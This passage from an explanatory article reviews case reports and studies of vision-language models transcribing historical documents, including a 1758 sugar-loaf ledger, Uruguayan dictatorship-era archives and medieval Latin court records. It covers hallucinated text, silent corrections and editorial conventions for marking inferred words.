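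The sum test can even favour changing what is printed. If the wholesaler added the rows incorrectly and printed €1,480, an exact copy fails the test, while a model that changes the total to €1,430 passes. A misreading can also fit the sum, as in a ledger entry for sugar described in the next section. When the test fails, a person should therefore check the page, and software should not correct the value automatically.

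Asking a system where it found each value would make some of the remaining errors easier to catch. For the payment notice, the system would have had to point to the claim's status, which a reviewer could see was the wrong place. LlamaIndex's benchmark gives credit only if the value is correct and the system marks its position on the page accurately enough. The best system's F1 was 46.4% on this test, compared with 84.9% when it only had to name the right page. The general-purpose models and coding agents scored zero because they did not return locations by default. A location can't confirm that a field is blank, because a correct null has nothing to point to, so the reviewer still has to find where the value would be and check that it is empty.

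## Case reports from historical archives

Historians and archivists often write case reports on what a vision-language model did with a single page. One of the most detailed is about a loaf of sugar. These reports give much more detail than a benchmark, including which marks are ambiguous and what the page's writer probably meant.

### Units that the clerk never wrote

In *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?* (2025), the historian Mark Humphries describes testing an unreleased Google model that turned out to be an early version of Gemini 3. He gave it a page from a merchant's daybook, a running record of sales, kept in Albany, New York, in 1758, and prompted it to transcribe the text exactly as it appeared.

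One line reads "To 1 loff Sugar 14 5 @ 1/4 0 19 1". The model wrote "14 lb 5 oz" instead of "14 5".

Merchants at the time sold sugar in hard cones, or loaves, and charged by weight. The price "1/4" means 1 shilling and 4 pence, and "0 19 1" is a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. A shilling is 12 pence and a pound weight is 16 ounces, so the total confirms the model's interpretation:

1. The price is 12 + 4 = 16 pence per pound.
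2. The total is 19 × 12 + 1 = 229 pence.
3. The weight is 229 / 16 = 14.3125 pounds.
4. The fraction is 0.3125 × 16 = 5 ounces, which gives 14 lb 5 oz.

The units were right in meaning but wrong as transcription, because the clerk did not write them. The model inserted them to fit a template. It also changed a price of "2/", meaning 2 shillings, to "2/0". Both changes might help someone compiling the merchant's accounts, but the prompt had asked for an exact copy.

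It is unclear how much the model had to infer. Humphries first read the weight as "145" and later as "14 5", calling the space ambiguous. One reader of the article thought the gap before the 5 was slightly wider than the one before the 4. A tiny mark above the 1 may stand for pounds. If the model could detect the gap, the only other information it needed was that sugar was sold by weight.

Humphries tried hundreds of times to get the test model to read the page again, but failed. A later version, described in Humphries's *The Sugar Loaf Test* (2025), almost always wrote "14 5" when given the same instructions. In its reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, it often still interpreted the figures as 14 lb 5 oz, so a model can interpret an entry and still copy it as written.

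### A misreading that fits the total

Humphries then gave the models a new prompt that asked for a reformatted ledger with standardised units and prices, and with clarifications in square brackets. Gemini 3 gave the correct weight for the sugar in all 20 runs.

GPT-5.1 had trouble reading the page. In a typical answer, it gave the weight as 15¼ pounds and the price as 1s 3d. It added a note that the weight was hard to read and had been inferred from the price and the total.

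Humphries calls this logic incorrect because it gives £0.953125, while the ledger's total is about £0.9542. Humphries does not convert these amounts to pence, but doing so shows that they differ by a quarter of a penny. At 15 pence per pound, 15.25 pounds cost 228.75 pence, and the ledger's total is 229 pence. A clerk rounding to the nearest penny would have written that total.

Many other wrong readings would also fit the total. At 16 pence per pound or less, an ounce costs at most a penny, so some weight in whole ounces always comes within a halfpenny of the total. For example, 16 lb 6 oz at 1s 2d per pound costs 229.25 pence.

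The total therefore confirms a weight of 14 lb 5 oz only if the price of 1s 4d is correct. GPT-5.1 got the price wrong and, according to its own explanation, chose a weight to match. Arithmetic checks, like those used for invoices, are weak evidence when a model may have used the total to choose the value being checked.

### A missing price and an invented currency

Another entry in the daybook is for half a gallon of "Cordeal" at 2s 9d (33 pence), with no price per gallon. Gemini added the correct price, 5s 6d (66 pence), in square brackets. The prompt had asked for unit prices and invited clarifications, so this addition was not a transcription error. But the model also wrote "Cordeals" for "Cordeal" outside the brackets, where a reader would take it for the clerk's spelling.

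Humphries next tested whether Gemini would accept a false claim about the page. He removed the unit prices and final sums from the image and told the model that the amounts were in a code of "snorks", "quants" and "Kales", with 15 Kales in a quant and 43 quants in a snork.

Gemini followed the prompt, which named an invented currency, in 11 of 20 runs. In most of the others, it rejected the currency because the ledger's sums did not fit it. In one answer, Gemini compared two amounts that it took to be for rum. The table shows the price per gallon calculated from each amount.

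| Currency | 30 gallons for 6/15/0 | ¾ gallon for 0/3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds, shillings and pence | 54 pence | 54.7 pence |
| Snorks, quants and Kales | 136.5 Kales | 66.7 Kales |

The model's objection was sound. The two prices nearly match in the real currency, but in the invented one the first is about twice the second.

So the same model, given the same image and prompt, could either accept a false claim or use the page to reject it. With 11 acceptances in 20 runs, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Humphries also calls the prompt sloppy because it asked for amounts in British pounds without saying what a snork was worth. That gave the model a practical reason to use the real currency.

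### Reasoning or familiar ledgers?

Humphries interprets these results as "emergent neuro-symbolic reasoning", meaning that Gemini has learned to apply rules to quantities as well as predict likely text. He also considers a simpler explanation. Gemini's training data almost certainly included similar ledgers, so it may have learned to predict a weight after a loaf of sugar. The data might even have included the same price and total together. It is very unlikely to have included this page, because Humphries photographed the unpublished original himself.

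To test the simpler explanation, Humphries's colleague Lianne Leddy wrote out a fictitious ledger in another invented currency. Each of its six entries lacked a price, a quantity or a total, and the models had to work out the relative values of the currency's units. Over 25 runs per model, Gemini did far better than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini could not have got these answers from remembered sums, so it must have been able to do this kind of arithmetic.

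Part of Gemini's lead over GPT-5.1 came from better reading, since GPT-5.1 consistently worked out the currency and five of the six missing values when it received the ledger as text. It failed on the sixth, for a loaf of sugar priced by weight. Dividing the total by the price gave the loaf's weight, 10.5, but GPT-5.1 answered either 1 loaf or 10.5 loaves. Gemini always got this item right, which required both the arithmetic and some knowledge of how merchants sold sugar.

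The fictitious ledger shows what Gemini can do, but not how the early version arrived at "lb" and "oz" in the daybook. Researchers could test this by leaving "14 5" on the page and changing the total to 18s 1d, the price of 13 lb 9 oz. A model that worked from the sum might change the weight or point out the conflict, while one that only added the expected units would still write "14 lb 5 oz".

FromThePage, which runs a transcription platform for libraries and archives, puts less weight on the arithmetic than Humphries does. According to *How Good HTR is Changing What & How We're Transcribing* (2026), the main benefit is that Gemini will transcribe account books at all, since volunteers tend to avoid them.

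### Recognising the North-West Rebellion

A model can also infer what a page is about from a few legible words. FromThePage's *AI With Historical Instincts?* (2026) describes a page from Queen's University Archives in Canada that has very difficult handwriting and unfamiliar French names. In its reasoning trace, Gemini mentioned the names "Gervais" and "Toussaint Laplante", the places Fish Creek and Batoche, and the words "Rebel" and "Battle". It concluded from these that the page was about the North-West Rebellion of 1885.

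FromThePage used its standard prompt and supplied no earlier pages, so the clues must have come from the page itself. Identifying the event could help the model read a faint "Batoche", but could also mislead it if the writer mentioned an unrelated place with a similar name.

The report does not show that either happened. It gives no example of a word that Gemini read differently because of the rebellion, and a reasoning trace may not accurately describe how a model produced its answer. A direct test would compare the model's readings of a difficult name shown alone and shown on the full page.

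### Names added to Uruguayan documents

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) examined a larger sample of 175 page images from a microfilm archive produced mainly during Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most pages are typewritten, but the scans are badly degraded. Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers tested only systems they could run locally. The table shows six of the 17 they tested.

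| System | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | 1.7% | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| Surya-OCR | 4.0% | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| docTR (traditional) | 5.7% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | 6.0% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| PP-OCRv5 (traditional) | 8.2% | 10.9% | 22.4% |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 11.9% | 20.9% | 29.6% |

Every vision-language model had a lower median WER than every traditional system. The means favour the vision-language models less, because they failed badly on some pages. docTR had a lower mean CER than 9 of the 13 vision-language models, if Qwen's result is the one from its reasoning mode.

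Gardella and colleagues describe four types of error:

- **Missing text.** Models skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating themselves, often when they reached a long row of dots.
- **Corrected spelling.** Qwen corrected the misspelling "avejas" but copied "permamentes" as written.
- **Added text.** Models wrote plausible words where nothing was readable, and added names to lists of people even when the print was clear.
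- **Changed meaning.** Models replaced people's names or countries with others, usually where the original was clearly legible.

Different models invented different words for the same unreadable area, although the prompt instructed them to mark unreadable text as "[ilegible]" and not to invent anything. The image supported none of these words, which suggests that the models filled in likely words.

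Researchers use this archive to investigate human rights abuses and identify victims, so a false name on a list could do far more harm than its tiny effect on CER suggests.

Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not count them, so their results do not show how often models add names to lists. They call an output a hallucination if it is plausible but unsupported or contradicted by the image. As in the benchmarks, this label does not identify what caused the error.

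The prompt may also have contributed. For models that accepted free-form instructions, it described the page as a typewritten document from the Uruguayan dictatorship. That could make the models more likely to read some names and institutions, but the researchers report no comparison without that description.

### From single cases to rates

As a single case, the sugar entry shows that a model told to copy exactly may add units, but it cannot show how often this happens, especially because people are more likely to write about surprising results. In *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job*, alix-tz similarly criticizes another historian's claim, based on three documents, that Gemini had solved handwriting recognition. In one of those documents, Gemini marked a word as crossed out when it was not, and added an explanation for the nonexistent deletion.

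Results can also vary greatly between models. In *Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription*, staff at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln (UNL) tested three AI systems on a tree-planting form from 1941. Gemini 3 read the handwritten remarks, apparently correctly, as a note about good ground preparation and straight rows. Claude instead described a crew digging holes ahead of the planters, and Microsoft's Copilot wrote that the soil was good. Both invented remarks were plausible for such a form, but this example is again only one page.

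Humphries and Leddy provide better evidence of how often errors occur. In Humphries's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro transcribed 50 English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries ten times each. Excluding errors in capitalization and punctuation, it got 1.33% of words wrong. Including those errors, 61% of its errors made the text more conventional, and 6% affected names and numbers.

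Humphries found no invented text in 50 documents, but it could still occur in up to about 6% of similar documents. Repeating the test on the same pages does little to narrow this range. The result also depends on the definition of hallucination. Humphries counts only text "not derived from" the original, and it is debatable whether "lb" and "oz" would qualify.

The same model did much worse on medieval court records. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to transcribe 20 cases in heavily abbreviated Latin. It invented lines in nine of them and returned nothing for two. The prompt told it to give its best guess instead of marking doubtful words, which may have encouraged it to invent text. However, the handwriting, language and abbreviations also differ from those in Humphries's documents, so the results do not show how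 much the prompt contributed.

Different models also make some of the same errors. In Humphries's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's transcription had 139 errors in 10,060 words. Comparing it with the output of two other models exposed 106 of these errors. All three models made the other 33, and about a third of those were modernised or corrected spellings, such as "Moose" for "Mooss".

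### How archivists mark inferred text

Editors of historical documents also have to infer words, and they have developed ways to show readers where they did. *The Conventions of Textual Treatment*, a chapter from a guide to documentary editing, distinguishes silent changes, which leave no sign in the edited text, from overt ones, which appear in brackets or an accompanying note.

Some conventions also record the reason for an addition and how certain the editor is. EpiDoc's *Editorial restoration*, a guide to encoding ancient texts, puts restored letters in square brackets, as in "[In]comparabilis". One of its styles adds a question mark inside the brackets when the restoration is uncertain. An archival project's guide, *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, has one tag for missing text that an editor has deduced and another for text that is present but hard to read. With either tag,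 the editor can mark certainty as low, medium or high.

Following Humphries's second prompt, a model could write the sugar's weight as "14 [lb] 5 [oz]", which separates the clerk's figures from the added units. Such marking can fail, as when GPT-5.1 wrote "15¼ [lb]" and bracketed the unit but not the number it had inferred. A reader who relied on the brackets would take 15¼ for the clerk's own figure.

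Models may also fail to flag uncertain readings. *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), by an editor of the letters of US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, reports that Gemini tended not to indicate when it was unsure of a word. In one letter, it read "Vetos" as "Votes", which changed the meaning of a sentence about presidents rejecting bills.

Correcting a draft transcription can make errors harder to notice even as it reduces their number. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini correct a specialised model's transcription without seeing the manuscript. In four lines they examined closely, the errors fell from ten to four. But three of those four were plausible wrong words or similarly misleading, compared with only one of the original ten. Gemini introduced one of the three by changing a word that the specialised model had read correctly from clear handwriting. Zhang and colleagues therefore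 advise readers to use the corrected text only alongside the uncorrected version.
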